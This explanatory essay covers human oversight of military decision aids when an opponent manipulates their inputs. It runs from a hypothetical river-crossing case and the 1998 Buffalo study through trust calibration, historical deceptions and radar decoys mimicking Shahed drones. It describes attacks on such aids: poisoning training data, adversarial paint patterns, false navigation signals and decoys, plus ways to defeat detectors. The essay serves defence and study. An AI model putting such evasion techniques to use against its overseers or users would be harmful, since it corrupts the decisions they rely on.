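# Overseeing AI decision aids when an opponent manipulates their inputs

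## Decision aids, trust and an opponent who controls the inputs

A decision aid is a computer system that turns data, such as radar returns, photographs, medical records or intelligence reports, into an assessment or a recommendation for a person who then decides. That person, the operator, can accept the aid's advice, check it or reject it. Most research on decision aids concerns unintended errors, such as those caused by a failing sensor, a software fault or a situation the designers did not foresee. The problem is different when an intelligent adversary, the opponent, manipulates the aid's inputs to cause a wrong decision. The aid may then work as its designers intended and still give advice that helps the opponent.

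### One recommendation, from the world to the action

In an invented case, an army headquarters defends a river that the enemy can cross in force at only two places, one in the east and one in the west. The headquarters has a single reserve, strong enough to stop the crossing if it waits at the right place. Drones photograph the far bank. A decision aid labels the vehicles in the images and predicts which crossing the enemy will use, and an intelligence officer, the operator, decides whether to send the reserve there. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes RAID, a real program in which the US military research agency DARPA investigated whether software could estimate and anticipate what an enemy would do.

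Between the far bank and the movement of the reserve lie several steps, and an opponent can intervene at each.

| Step | What happens at the river | What an opponent can do |
|---|---|---|
| World | Vehicles gather on the far bank | Hide real vehicles, move others for show, set out decoys (false objects made to pass for real ones) |
| Sensor | Drones take photographs and record positions | Send false navigation signals, so that a true image carries a false location |
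| Data | The aid stores the images beside files on enemy units and habits | Plant false reports or corrupt the files |
| Model | Software labels the vehicles and predicts a crossing | Corrupt the examples from which the software learned, or paint vehicles with patterns that it misreads |
| Display | A map shows the predicted crossing | Break into the system and change the map |
| Operator | The officer weighs the map against other knowledge | Confirm the false picture through another channel, such as an informant |
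| Action | The reserve moves | Watch the response and adjust the deception |

Information is lost along this chain even when nobody interferes. Llinas, Drury and colleagues (1998), in *Studies and Analyses of Vulnerabilities in Aided Adversarial Decision Making*, traced the losses for aids that combine many sensors. Sensors capture only what their type and position allow, processing condenses the data, and the display shows only part of the result. The operator's understanding of the aid can make up for some of these losses or make them worse. An officer who knows that the aid handles fog badly can look for information beyond the screen, while one who misunderstands the aid may ignore a cue that mattered. An opponent can exploit these losses. A photograph may show an inflatable tank with no track marks behind it, but once the aid has reduced the picture to the label "tank", the map doesn't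 show that the marks are missing.

Llinas and colleagues also separated two kinds of attack, following Air Force doctrine of the time. An attacker can manipulate internal information by breaking into the computers, or external information, meaning whatever the sensors will pick up. The distinction matters for defence because passwords and intrusion alarms do nothing against a decoy in a field. Llinas and colleagues thought a defender had much less control over the external kind.

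An attacker who wants a particular wrong decision must also leave the aid working. The authors wrote that a knowledge-based system "should be deceived, not jammed", meaning that it must still produce an answer, and the answer must contain an error that gives the deceiver an advantage. They listed weaknesses that make this possible, including that such systems rely on the past, are based on published doctrine, fail to cross-check, and tend to dismiss surprises as anomalies when they may be clues. If the aid at the river treats bridging equipment as the best sign of a crossing, and the enemy knows or guesses this, the enemy may be able to mislead it by parking a few bridging vehicles in the west.

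### How an opponent differs from noise and breakdown

Statistical decision theory usually assumes that the world does not respond to the decision maker's choices. Fog, for example, is equally likely whichever crossing the headquarters guards. Llinas and colleagues contrasted this with game theory, the mathematics of interacting decision makers, in which the other player pursues an objective and takes the first player's likely choices into account. An active opponent can therefore leave the aid alone for months and interfere only on the night it plans to cross, whereas a camera fault could happen on any day.

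An opponent can also aim for the most damaging error. Suppose that 54 vehicles are near the east crossing and 46 near the west, and that the aid predicts the side where it counts more vehicles. If fog hides ten of the hundred at random, the aid counts on average about 49 in the east and 41 in the west, and its prediction is almost certainly still correct. An enemy who can choose which ten to hide will hide them all in the east, so the count becomes 44 to 46 and the reserve goes west. Random fog would cause that reversal only about once in 700 times. The aid misses a tenth of the vehicles in both cases, so its error rate does not distinguish them.

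Finally, an opponent adapts to inspection, which an equipment fault such as a cracked lens does not. An enemy who learns that the headquarters now checks bridging vehicles can stage something else. However, the enemy has limited equipment and time, and Llinas and colleagues treated the success of an internal attack as dependent on how well one side can model the other side's aid.

When an opponent can manipulate the inputs, the operator also has reason to ask why the evidence is visible at all, a question that ordinary error analysis leaves out. Llinas and colleagues observed that the sender's objectives may matter more to the receiver than the information itself. An officer who asks whether the enemy wanted the drones to photograph those vehicles is considering a deception hypothesis, the explicit possibility that the opponent arranged the evidence. Llinas and colleagues conceded that the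 game theory of their day was too simple to apply directly to such cases. Their basic two-player model assumed that each side knows the other's objectives and options, which is what a deceiver tries to prevent.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) starts from the same definition. For an operator with one recommendation on the screen, it is more useful to define trust narrowly, as the operator's belief that the aid will be right in the case at hand. Reliance is what the operator does, and researchers can measure it by how often the operator follows the aid's advice.

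Operators' reliance on an aid does not always match their trust in it. An exhausted officer may follow a prediction he doubts because he has no time to check it, and an officer who is very confident in her own judgment may overrule an aid she considers good. In Victor Riley's model of automation use, which Llinas and colleagues reviewed, reliance depends on workload, perceived risk and the operator's self-confidence as well as on trust. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, compared six studies of AI advice and found that reliance did not always fall as far as reported trust. The evidence is thin because only one of the six studies deliberately introduced AI errors and then measured how people's behavior changed. It is still a reason not to treat an operator's stated doubts as proof that the operator has stopped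 following the aid.

Trust is calibrated when it matches the aid's actual chance of being right under present conditions. Suppose an aid predicts correctly in 90 percent of exercises but in only 60 percent of cases where the enemy stages a display. An officer who expects 90 percent accuracy has calibrated trust during the exercises but trusts the aid far too much during a staged display, though the aid itself need not have changed.

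Over-reliance means following advice that the operator should have checked or rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring advice that was good enough to use. Lee and See called these failures misuse and disuse, and cautioned that real reliance comes in degrees. An opponent can benefit from either. If the officer over-relies on manipulated advice, the reserve goes to the wrong crossing. An enemy can also deprive the defence of a sound aid by convincing the officer that it is compromised. According to the Air Force doctrine that Llinas and colleagues drew on, one aim of an information attack is to destroy an adversary's confidence in its own systems and push it back to less technical means.

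Well-calibrated trust alone does not guarantee good decisions. The National Academies committee cited research in which better-calibrated trust failed to improve joint performance, and an analysis showing that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine tend to succeed and fail on the same cases. At the river, this would happen if the officer checked each prediction against the same drone photographs. The decoys that mislead the aid would mislead the officer too, so even an officer who knew how often the aid errs would have no better source to rely on.

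### Hits, false alarms and Bayes' rule

Suppose the headquarters adds a detector that searches each batch of images for signs of staging. A hit is a deceptive batch that the detector flags, and a false alarm is an honest batch that it flags. The base rate is the share of all batches that are deceptive. An operator who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the batch is deceptive, and the detector's hit rate alone is not enough to determine this.

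Take 1,000 batches, of which the enemy has staged 20, a base rate of 2 percent. Let the detector catch 90 percent of the staged batches and raise a false alarm on 5 percent of the honest ones. It then produces 18 hits and, from the 980 honest batches, 49 false alarms. Of the 67 alarms only 18 are real, so an alarm means deception with a probability of about 27 percent. Bayes' rule states the same calculation in general form:

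P(deception | alarm) = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [(hit rate × base rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

With the numbers above, this is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.049), or about 27 percent. If the enemy stages 200 batches in 1,000 instead of 20, the same detector yields 180 hits and 40 false alarms. The probability that an alarm means deception rises to about 82 percent, entirely because the base rate is higher.

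In medicine or engineering, an analyst can often estimate a base rate from past cases and expect it to hold for a while. At the river, the enemy sets the base rate and will probably raise it just before the attack. The enemy can also lower the hit rate by learning what the detector looks for, and the officer then has less reason to trust a batch that raises no alarm. If the detector catches only 30 percent of staged batches and the base rate is 20 percent, a batch that raises no alarm has about a 16 percent chance of being staged, compared with less than 3 percent at the original hit rate.

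Lowering the detector's threshold would catch more deceptions but also raise more false alarms. In a later call for research on trust and suspicion, the AFOSR, the US Air Force's office for basic research, described both kinds of error: missing a real attack (Type II) and reporting an innocent software bug as an attack (Type I), which takes up the time of scarce investigators. False alarms can also cause misses later because, as Llinas and colleagues noted, people eventually disregard an aid that raises too many of them.

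### The Buffalo project

Concern that opponents could deceive military decision aids predates the current generation of AI. Inknowvation's *Counter-Deception Support for Expert Systems*, the record of a US Navy research award, describes a 1989 contract based on the premise that automatic aids for assessing situations and planning "are vulnerable to deception in adversarial situations". Researchers at the State University of New York at Buffalo connected this concern to the psychology of trust. James Llinas, Colin Drury, Wayne Bialas and An-che Chen carried out the first study for the Air Force between April 1996 and February 1997, and the Air Force Research Laboratory issued their report in February 1998. They called their subject "aided adversarial decision making".

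The aid they had in mind was a data-fusion system, which combines reports from many sensors and sources into one estimate. They used a standard military scheme with four levels. In the river example, level 1 locates and identifies each vehicle. Level 2 groups the vehicles into units and interprets what the units are doing. Level 3 judges the threat, which requires the capability, opportunity and intent to do harm. Level 4 adjusts the process itself, for example by sending the drones to look elsewhere. Errors at one level can affect the levels above. The researchers pointed out that a small, steady bias in measured positions could make the software register a manoeuvre that never took place or, in a crowded scene, confuse one vehicle with another. The mistaken identities would then enter the higher-level judgements.

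Their general model had two sides, each with a commander, a data-fusion aid and sensors observing the same battlefield, so each side's actions changed what the other's sensors picked up. They assumed a single experienced commander, working under time pressure, who learned about the battlefield mainly from the aid's display but also from unofficial sources such as the news or conversations with colleagues. The model remained a diagram, and they acknowledged that they had not yet worked out how to represent the adversary. The report is a survey and a framework, with no new experiments.

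Llinas and colleagues found that researchers had studied how people come to trust machines, often by analogy with trust between people, but had not considered machines that a hostile party might be corrupting. They adopted an account in which trust rests on expecting a partner to keep behaving in an orderly way, to be competent, and to meet its obligations, and argued that corrupted information could break any of these expectations. They also suspected that new users would read too much into a short run of good performance, to the point where operators who knew less about an aid might trust it more. They recommended research on which information an aid depends on most and on patterns of human trust in automation. Two theses at the Air Force Institute of Technology soon addressed related questions: Fields's *The Effect of External Safeguards on Human-Information System Trust* (2001) and Daly's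 *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (2002).

### The trust questionnaire

The same project produced a questionnaire that researchers still use widely to measure trust in machines. Most later work cites the version that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in a journal in 2000. The Air Force issued an earlier version in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). That report lists Llinas as a fourth author and has the same contract number, work unit and dates as the first Buffalo report.

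Earlier researchers had derived the questions from theory, but Jian and colleagues wanted to derive them from data. Seven students of linguistics or English helped assemble a list of 96 words related to trust. Another 120 people rated how strongly each word suggested trust or distrust, some thinking of people, some of machines and some of trust in general. The trust and distrust ratings were strongly negatively correlated, at about −0.95, so the team concluded that one scale could cover both. Thirty more participants then judged the similarity of every pair among 30 of the words. The team used the resulting clusters for machines to write 12 statements for an operator to rate from 1 to 7. The first is "The system is deceptive", and others concern reliability, security and the operator's wariness.

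None of these participants operated a decision aid, let alone one under attack. The questionnaire's developers called for researchers to validate it by degrading a system's performance and checking whether ratings and reliance fell together. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert assessment of the questionnaire, the developers tested single words, and it is unclear whether they ever tested the finished statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, found that the original form skews answers toward positive ratings. The National Academies committee cited newer evidence that distrust is related to trust but distinct from it, and saw merit in measuring the two separately.

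The questionnaire also has no statement about whether somebody else has manipulated the inputs. All 12 statements concern the system or the operator's feelings about it. An officer at the river might therefore rate the aid as honest, dependable and familiar, and be right about all three, while the enemy feeds it a staged scene.

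## How past deception campaigns misled their targets

Long before computers did part of this work, commanders relied on intelligence staffs to turn scattered reports into assessments, and opponents learned to shape those reports. Three campaigns left enough evidence to show how: the Allied deception around the Normandy landings of 1944, the Egyptian and Syrian preparations for war in October 1973, and the Serbian use of decoys against NATO aircraft in Kosovo in 1999. People did nearly all the interpreting in the first two, but in Kosovo pilots and analysts depended heavily on sensors, and they still disagree about what the bombs hit.

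### Operation Fortitude, 1944

By early 1944 the German high command was preparing for an invasion of France and expected the main landing in the Pas-de-Calais, the region opposite Dover. Scott Farquhar explains why this was reasonable in a chapter of *Weaving the Tangled Web* (Rein, 2018), a US Army collection of case studies. The Channel is narrowest there, so ships could cross quickly under the densest air cover. The region also had several good ports and offered the shortest route into Germany. Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, who commanded the defence of northern France, put about eighteen divisions there and only five in Normandy, where the Allies meant to land.

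Operation Fortitude was the Allied deception plan to protect the Normandy landing. Its northern half threatened Norway. Its southern half, Fortitude South, simulated a second invasion force in south-east England so that the Germans would keep guarding the Pas-de-Calais even after troops had landed in Normandy.

The British deception staff concluded that Germany had only two useful sources on southern England, spies and intercepted radio signals, because German reconnaissance aircraft rarely got through. The Allies controlled both. The British security service, MI5, had caught the German spies in Britain and ran double agents who sent Germany whatever the British wrote for them. Signals units moved around the south-east transmitting the radio traffic of an imaginary First US Army Group under General George Patton, while the real invasion force in the south-west used telephone lines and messengers.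 Hundreds of dummy landing craft lay at six sites around Dover. The air forces produced the evidence that took the most resources, directing about four times as much bombing at the Pas-de-Calais as at Normandy.

The most important double agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British code-named GARBO. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, he and his case officer invented 27 sub-agents, and more than 500 radio messages passed between GARBO and the German station in Madrid from January 1944 to the Normandy landings. They had built his reputation partly on true information that arrived too late to use. In November 1942 he sent a letter reporting an Allied convoy in Mediterranean camouflage. It was postmarked before the landings in North Africa but reached the Germans too late to warn them, and they replied that his reports were "magnificent". By 1944 the Germans had a real record of his accuracy,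 but the British had chosen every item in it. On 9 June, three days after the Normandy landings, GARBO reported that Patton's army group had not moved and that Normandy was a diversion.

British codebreakers were reading German signals, and this intelligence, code-named ULTRA, let the deceivers check whether the Germans believed such messages. The Cipher Brief's *Bodyguard of Lies* describes decrypts showing that the Germans forwarded many of GARBO's messages to Berlin marked "urgent". The questions that German intelligence sent to its agents also showed the deceivers what it did not know. DVIDS, the US military's media service, recounts that American codebreakers were also reading the reports of Japan's ambassador in Berlin, a close associate of Hitler.

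German pilots discovered and avoided virtually all the fake airfields, according to *Fortitude South*, an article in a US Army intelligence bulletin, but the high command went on believing in the army group. The landing itself was the strongest evidence against that belief. Rommel proposed moving divisions from the Pas-de-Calais to Normandy, but according to MI5, his superior, Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, overruled him. MI5 reports that two armoured and 19 infantry divisions stayed behind through July and August. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) describes a shorter delay, of six weeks after the landing.

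Those divisions stayed partly because of Fortitude, but also because they were already in place and Allied bombing had damaged the bridges and railways they would have needed. The Germans were also never certain of the Allies' plans. Daniel and colleagues distinguish misdirection, which makes a target confident in one wrong answer, from confusion, which leaves it unsure what to believe. On a scale from complete confusion to complete misdirection, they place Fortitude South, just before the landing, about three-quarters of the way toward misdirection, since German troops still covered the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg. The Allies' task was easier because they were prolonging a belief that the Germans already held.

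### The October 1973 war

In 1973, Israeli military intelligence worked from an assumption that became notorious as "the Concept". According to Tal Tovy, in another chapter of Rein's collection, it held that Egypt would not attack until it could strike deep inside Israel, above all at the air bases, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israeli intelligence did not expect Egypt to have that capability before 1975 or 1976. In April 1973, the chief of staff and his deputy said they did not expect war before mid-1977.

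This reasoning suited a war to recover the whole Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. In October 1972, however, President Anwar Sadat settled on a smaller aim, which was to send troops across the Suez Canal and hold a strip eight to twelve kilometres wide, protected by anti-aircraft and anti-tank weapons. Egypt could attempt this without the long-range weapons that Israel was watching for. Tovy faults Israeli intelligence officers for studying Egypt's capabilities and neglecting its intentions.

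From 1968 the Egyptian army held large exercises each spring and autumn, called Tahrir, or Liberation. Israel knew the guidelines and scenario of the autumn 1973 exercise, judged it identical to earlier ones and raised no alarm as troops and equipment gathered near the canal. A false alarm that spring had also strengthened the Concept. In April and May, reports of artillery and bridging equipment on the Egyptian bank led Israel to raise its alert, begin mobilising reserves and move supply depots forward. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, insisted that war was very unlikely, and his standing rose when none came. Tovy leaves open whether Egypt had intended to attack in May, so the alarm may have conditioned the Israelis without anyone planning it.

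The planners of Egypt's political deception first studied interviews with Israeli leaders to find out what Israel believed. Such interviews were plentiful because an election was due in October. The planners then used newspapers, foreign correspondents and Sadat's speeches to reinforce those beliefs. They encouraged stories that Egypt's army had decayed since Sadat expelled his Soviet advisers in 1972, that Egypt and Syria were quarrelling, and that Egypt now put its hopes in diplomacy and Arab oil. In March 1973 the Israeli newspaper *Maariv* repeated an American correspondent's account, taken from Egyptian sources, of poorly maintained equipment and vulnerable air defences. Egypt could learn how such stories were received from the Israeli press, which reported Egyptian statements and quoted the officials who found them reassuring.

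Tovy cannot say how much of the diplomacy was part of the plan, because the relevant archives are unavailable. Egypt's foreign minister met his American counterpart several times that year without knowing about the deception. If the talks did serve as cover, even a skilled questioner would have found nothing false in what the minister said.

*Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) discusses Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five surprise attacks, including the 1973 attack on Israel. In every case, the victim had specific indications of an attack but discounted them because they conflicted with a long-held assumption. American intelligence also failed to foresee the 1973 attack. According to Heuer, its own review found that analysts had compared each day's reports with the previous day's and had not systematically considered the accumulated evidence. The Syrian army was stationed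 close to Israeli lines all year, so it needed few new movements to attack. Israeli intelligence interpreted the movements it saw as defensive or as preparation for a limited operation.

### Decoys in Kosovo, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 over Serbia's treatment of Kosovo's Albanians. Some strikes targeted Serbian forces inside Kosovo, where pilots looked for tanks, artillery and armoured personnel carriers. Because no NATO army threatened them on the ground, Serbian units could scatter, hide their vehicles under trees and in villages, and travel in civilian cars that pilots were forbidden to attack. They also put out decoys. The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo* reported fake guns and painted roads. Haun (2019), a pilot who flew 28 missions there, recalls in *Attacking Fielded Forces* that decoys multiplied as the war went on.

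Haun flew above 10,000 feet to avoid ground fire, and Serbian forces controlled much of what he could see from there. He searched with stabilised binoculars and plotted targets on paper maps. The weather helped the defenders. *Disjointed War*, a study by the research organisation RAND, counts only 21 days of good weather in the 78-day campaign. The defenders also got feedback easily, because troops on the ground could see which vehicles and which decoys drew bombs. Haun found that NATO's tactics rarely worked for more than a few days.

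One of Haun's strikes shows how expectation can fill gaps in the evidence even without a decoy. On 11 May a drone had detected Serbian vehicles entering a large building elsewhere. The next day Haun noticed a long metal barn, with muddy tracks leading to it from earth banks like those that protected Serbian tanks. He inferred that the barn held armour and got permission to attack. When he returned in 2010, a local man confirmed that the earthworks had been military. But of the six strike sites Haun visited, this was the only one where witnesses did not confirm his report. Witnesses confirmed his reports at every site where he had actually seen the target.

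The official count of destroyed equipment began to fall as soon as the war ended. *Disjointed War* compares the rival figures with each other and with Yugoslavia's declarations under a regional arms-control agreement.

| Basis of the count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
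| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Fall in Yugoslavia's declared national holdings, January 1999 to January 2000 | 9 (tanks only) | 20 | 15 |

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. In June the US defence secretary, William Cohen, spoke of vehicles and guns destroyed. NATO's September figures were for "successful strikes", in which an aircraft had delivered its weapons on what looked like a valid target and at least two sources confirmed this. The Independent reported how NATO sorted 181 claimed strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns: inspectors found 26 wrecks, several sources supported another 67 claims, 19 were duplicates, 60 were impossible to confirm and nine had hit decoys. The total of 93 is the wrecks plus the 67 supported claims. Haun describes those 67 vehicles as severely damaged, but NATO's definition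 of a successful strike does not require severe damage. On a literal reading, a pilot's report and the video from the same cockpit would count as two sources, and a good decoy could fool both.

*Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, explains that *Newsweek*'s much lower figures came from a working draft by a NATO team that had searched the strike sites. Dejevsky (2000), in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed, says US air force*, reported that the team had logged 58 accurate strikes, compared with the 744 NATO had confirmed. The two sides then disputed whether the Serbs had removed wrecks. General John Corley, who led NATO's assessment, said that they had quickly removed damaged vehicles and that scars in the earth showed where they had towed them. *Newsweek*'s side replied in a letter in Air Force Magazine (2000) that the search team had looked for drag marks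 and found none. *Disjointed War* also calls large-scale removal doubtful, since the Yugoslav army had few heavy transporters and would have had to expose them to air attack. Haun disagrees in part. Villagers told him that the Serbs or the NATO-led peacekeepers had towed some vehicles away, and the only targets of his that the Serbs had left behind were those he hit in the last days of the war.

Figures from the Serbian side do not settle how much damage the strikes did. The Independent reported that the Serbian commander, General Pavković, claimed to have lost seven tanks, while Haun attributes a figure of 13 to the Serbian commander. The Serbian side had an obvious motive to understate its losses. The arms-control declarations cover the whole country, depend on Yugoslav honesty and reflect changes other than combat losses. *Disjointed War* concludes that the damage remains uncertain but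 that the strikes probably destroyed few vehicles outright.

Decoys account for only part of the gap. The nine that NATO identified make up 5 percent of the 181 claims. Even if all 60 unconfirmed strikes had also hit decoys, the share would be 38 percent, and duplicated reports, cloud and hidden real vehicles would still have contributed to the gap. Haun argues that the tank count was a poor measure because an army that fears air attack will hide its tanks, so a low count can mean the threat worked. He prefers to judge the bombing by whether it stopped Serbian forces from doing what they wanted. It failed that test, since they went on expelling civilians from Kosovo.

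### Confirming what the target believes

English Heritage's *D-Day's Bodyguard* notes that the Allied deceivers of 1944 followed the principle of reinforcing what the enemy expected. Rein calls this the Magruder Principle and considers it the nearest thing to a lasting rule of military deception. Heuer offered a psychological explanation for it, based on laboratory research.

People's expectations shape how they interpret evidence, especially when it is ambiguous, as intelligence usually is. Analysts also start work on a problem early, when the evidence is poorest, and experiments show that people who first see an image blurred find it harder to recognise even after it sharpens. New information then arrives gradually, and because no single report is strong enough to overturn the first impression, the analyst interprets each one to fit it. Once the analyst has written down a judgment, both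 the analyst and the organisation have a reason to defend it. Each of these effects makes it easier for a deceiver to reinforce a target's existing view than to change it.

The same tendency protects the deceiver from mistakes and leaks. In one experiment that Heuer describes, researchers asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and gave them scores unrelated to their answers. The participants kept their impressions of how well they had done even after the researchers explained that the scores were false. Heuer compares this to a wartime case in which the British tried to discredit one of their own double agents to make the others more credible. The Germans refused to believe that the man had changed sides, however blatantly he behaved.

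Heuer therefore doubted that more information or general vigilance would help much. He reported that additional information usually makes analysts more confident but not more accurate. Analysts on guard against deception are likely to distrust the reports that don't fit their existing view. If the deceiver is reinforcing that view, the reports they distrust may be the true ones.

Suspicion can also mislead when nobody is deceiving. Once an analyst adopts a deception hypothesis, it is hard to disprove, because almost any fact can be reinterpreted as part of the plot. In November 1977, four years after the surprise attack, Israeli military intelligence judged that Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was most likely a trick to cover preparations for another war. The offer was real and led to peace, and Heuer cites the case as a false alarm.

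Heuer acknowledged that his evidence came mainly from laboratories and that it is hard to prove that a particular bias caused a particular historical mistake. Analysts are also often right to discount a report that contradicts a well-supported view. Heuer pointed out that Ben-Zvi had examined only cases in which an attack came, and had left out those in which analysts rightly dismissed alarming signs as manoeuvres or bluff.

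### Whaley's cases and the missing failures

Heuer drew historical support from Barton Whaley's 1969 study, which covered 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91 percent of the cases where it was tried, and the deceiver exploited the target's preconceptions in 79 percent of the cases. Some warning was available to the victim every time.

These numbers support the general idea less firmly than they seem to. The 79 percent shows what deceivers usually tried, but testing Heuer's claim requires comparing success rates with and without a helpful preconception. If both percentages describe the same cases, deceptions that exploited no preconception succeeded at least 57 percent of the time, even if all the failures were among them. Working against a belief may be harder, but on these figures it often succeeded.

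Selection may also have inflated the 91 percent figure. Successful deceptions attract historians because they change battles. A target may ignore a failed deception, and the deceiver has little reason to publicize it. If half of all deceptions succeeded, successes would have to be about ten times as likely as failures to enter Whaley's collection to produce a 91 percent rate. If three-quarters succeeded, they would have to be a little more than three times as likely. Nobody knows the true ratio, but a threefold difference seems plausible for a collection built around surprise.

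Some deception campaigns failed. In 1943 the Allies ran Operation Cockade, which used double agents, imaginary units and false radio traffic to suggest a cross-Channel invasion that year. Farquhar writes that it did not convince the Germans. Its planners were trying to deceive the same German audience as Fortitude's planners and had many of the same tools.

Skeffington, in *Military Deception in Focus*, drew 40 historical battles at random to estimate how often commanders use deception. Deception occurred in 30 to 53 percent of them, compared with earlier estimates of more than 80 percent, which shows how much the choice of cases can change an estimate. The study's figure doesn't measure how often deception works. It is a better starting point than the earlier estimates for an operator who needs a base rate, although the share of battles that involve deception is not the share of individual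 reports that are false.

Whaley also found ten cases in which detailed plans for an attack reached the enemy beforehand. The enemy believed all five sets of fabricated plans and rejected four of the five genuine sets as fabrications. Commanders therefore misjudged nine of the ten, which is worse than chance. But this finding has the same selection problem, because a commander who believed a genuine plan would often have blocked the attack, and the episode might then never have entered a study of surprise.

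The experiments that Heuer cited recorded the participants who resisted a false impression as well as those who accepted it, so they give better grounds than Whaley's percentages for thinking that a deceiver gains by confirming what the target already believes. Neither source provides a success rate that an operator could safely use in Bayes' rule.

### Repetition, false targets and feedback

Repetition works differently, and it can defeat even an analyst who reasons perfectly. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack this autumn at 5 percent, and bridging equipment would appear in 90 percent of autumns with an attack and 10 percent of autumns without one. Seeing the equipment raises the chance to about 32 percent. But if the enemy also makes a habit of bringing the equipment forward for exercises in 90 percent of peaceful autumns, seeing it leaves the chance at 5 percent. The analyst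 can then tell an attack from an exercise only by a sign that an exercise would not produce.

Heuer described a related way to use repetition against a watch office. Its staff look for signs of attack all day, so it is hard to convince them that nothing is happening. A deceiver can instead provoke them into issuing several mistaken alerts, so that commanders are sceptical of the next one.

Flooding a target with false objects or threats requires less knowledge of what the target believes. A decoy in Kosovo succeeded if a pilot used a bomb or a few minutes on it. In 1944 the Allies threatened Scandinavia, southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean at the same time, and Daniel and colleagues credit these threats with helping to keep German forces in Norway and the Balkans. The German garrison in Norway numbered 400,000, while the Allied deception directed at it used fewer than 500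 people. A flood of reports can also discourage a target from seeking other sources. GARBO and his case officer wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words. MI5 reports that the official British history judged that German intelligence in Spain received so much from his network that it stopped trying to send other spies to Britain. The Germans gave up a chance to check his story against a source that the British might not have controlled.

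Feedback lets a deceiver drop a story that is failing and build on one that is working. In 1944 the deceivers got it from intercepted signals, and in 1973 from newspaper interviews. A defender can limit feedback by keeping quiet about which reports it believes, but its troop movements can also reveal this and are hard to hide.

The defender also depends on feedback, which the opponent can corrupt. CBS News (1999) reported that NATO lowered its count of targets hit in Kosovo after learning that some were decoys or the same vehicles hit several times. If developers used the uncorrected records to score an aid that identifies tanks, they would credit it with a correct answer each time a decoy fooled both the aid and the pilot.

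## Decoys and false navigation signals

An opponent can deceive a decision aid by placing decoys in the scene it observes, or by sending false navigation signals that make it measure a real scene incorrectly. Neither method alters the software, so an engineer who inspected it after an attack would find nothing to repair.

### How a cheap drone imitates an armed one

Russia regularly attacks Ukraine with large groups of long-range drones. The main armed type is the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia builds as the Geran-2. Cheaper drones fly among them, mostly the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, writes that these cheaper drones are mainly meant to distract and exhaust the air defences.

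Foam and wood reflect radar poorly, so a plain Gerbera would look much fainter than a Shahed. According to Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, both decoys therefore carry a Luneburg lens, which brings their radar signature close enough to an armed drone's that defenders treat them as a threat. The lens is a ball that bends radio waves more strongly at its centre than at its surface. Its refractive index, the measure of that bending power, follows the rule

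n(r) = √(2 − (r/R)²)

where r is the distance from the centre and R is the radius of the ball. The index falls from about 1.41 at the centre to 1, the same as air, at the surface. Parallel waves from a distant radar curve as they cross the ball and meet at a single point on the far side. A metal coating there reflects them, and they retrace their path toward the radar. A plain metal ball scatters most of the energy in other directions. With a radar wavelength of 3 centimetres, an ideal lens 10 centimetres wide gives about as strong an echo as a metal ball a metre wide. Because the lens is round, the echo also stays fairly steady as the drone turns. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia strikes Ukraine with decoy drones* quoted an early and less technical description from Yurii Ihnat of the Ukrainian Air Force, who spoke of a "3D-printed ball wrapped in foil".

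The radar correctly measures a decoy's position, speed and echo strength. The mistake comes when an operator or an aid infers that the object is armed. If decoys and armed drones produce the same echo, the echo doesn't change the probability that a drone is armed. When 40 percent of incoming drones are decoys, that probability is 60 percent, however good the radar is.

### How many of the drones are decoys

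*Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine* (Romanenko, 2025) reports that in February 2025 Ihnat put the mix of armed drones and decoys at half and half. Since September 2025, Ukrainian official reports have given an approximate number of armed drones within each total, and Anokhin compiled these numbers for the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. ThreatCluster's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* reproduces the institute's figures for April 2026. UNN's *Enemy increases number of decoy drones in night attacks on Ukraine* quotes Ukrainian officials' figures for a record night in July 2025.

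| Period | Drones launched | Armed Shahed types | Remainder, mostly decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| One night in July 2025 | 728 | about 300 | 59% |
| October to December 2025 | 15,876 | 9,483 | 40% |
| Night of 5–6 December 2025 | 653 | 300 | 54% |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 4,335 | 34% |

Decoys make up a larger share of large attacks than of small ones. Anokhin found that the armed share can reach 80 percent in limited, targeted raids, so a crew facing a small raid might expect one track in five to be a decoy. A crew facing 650 tracks should expect more than half to be decoys, and the monthly average would be a poor estimate for both crews.

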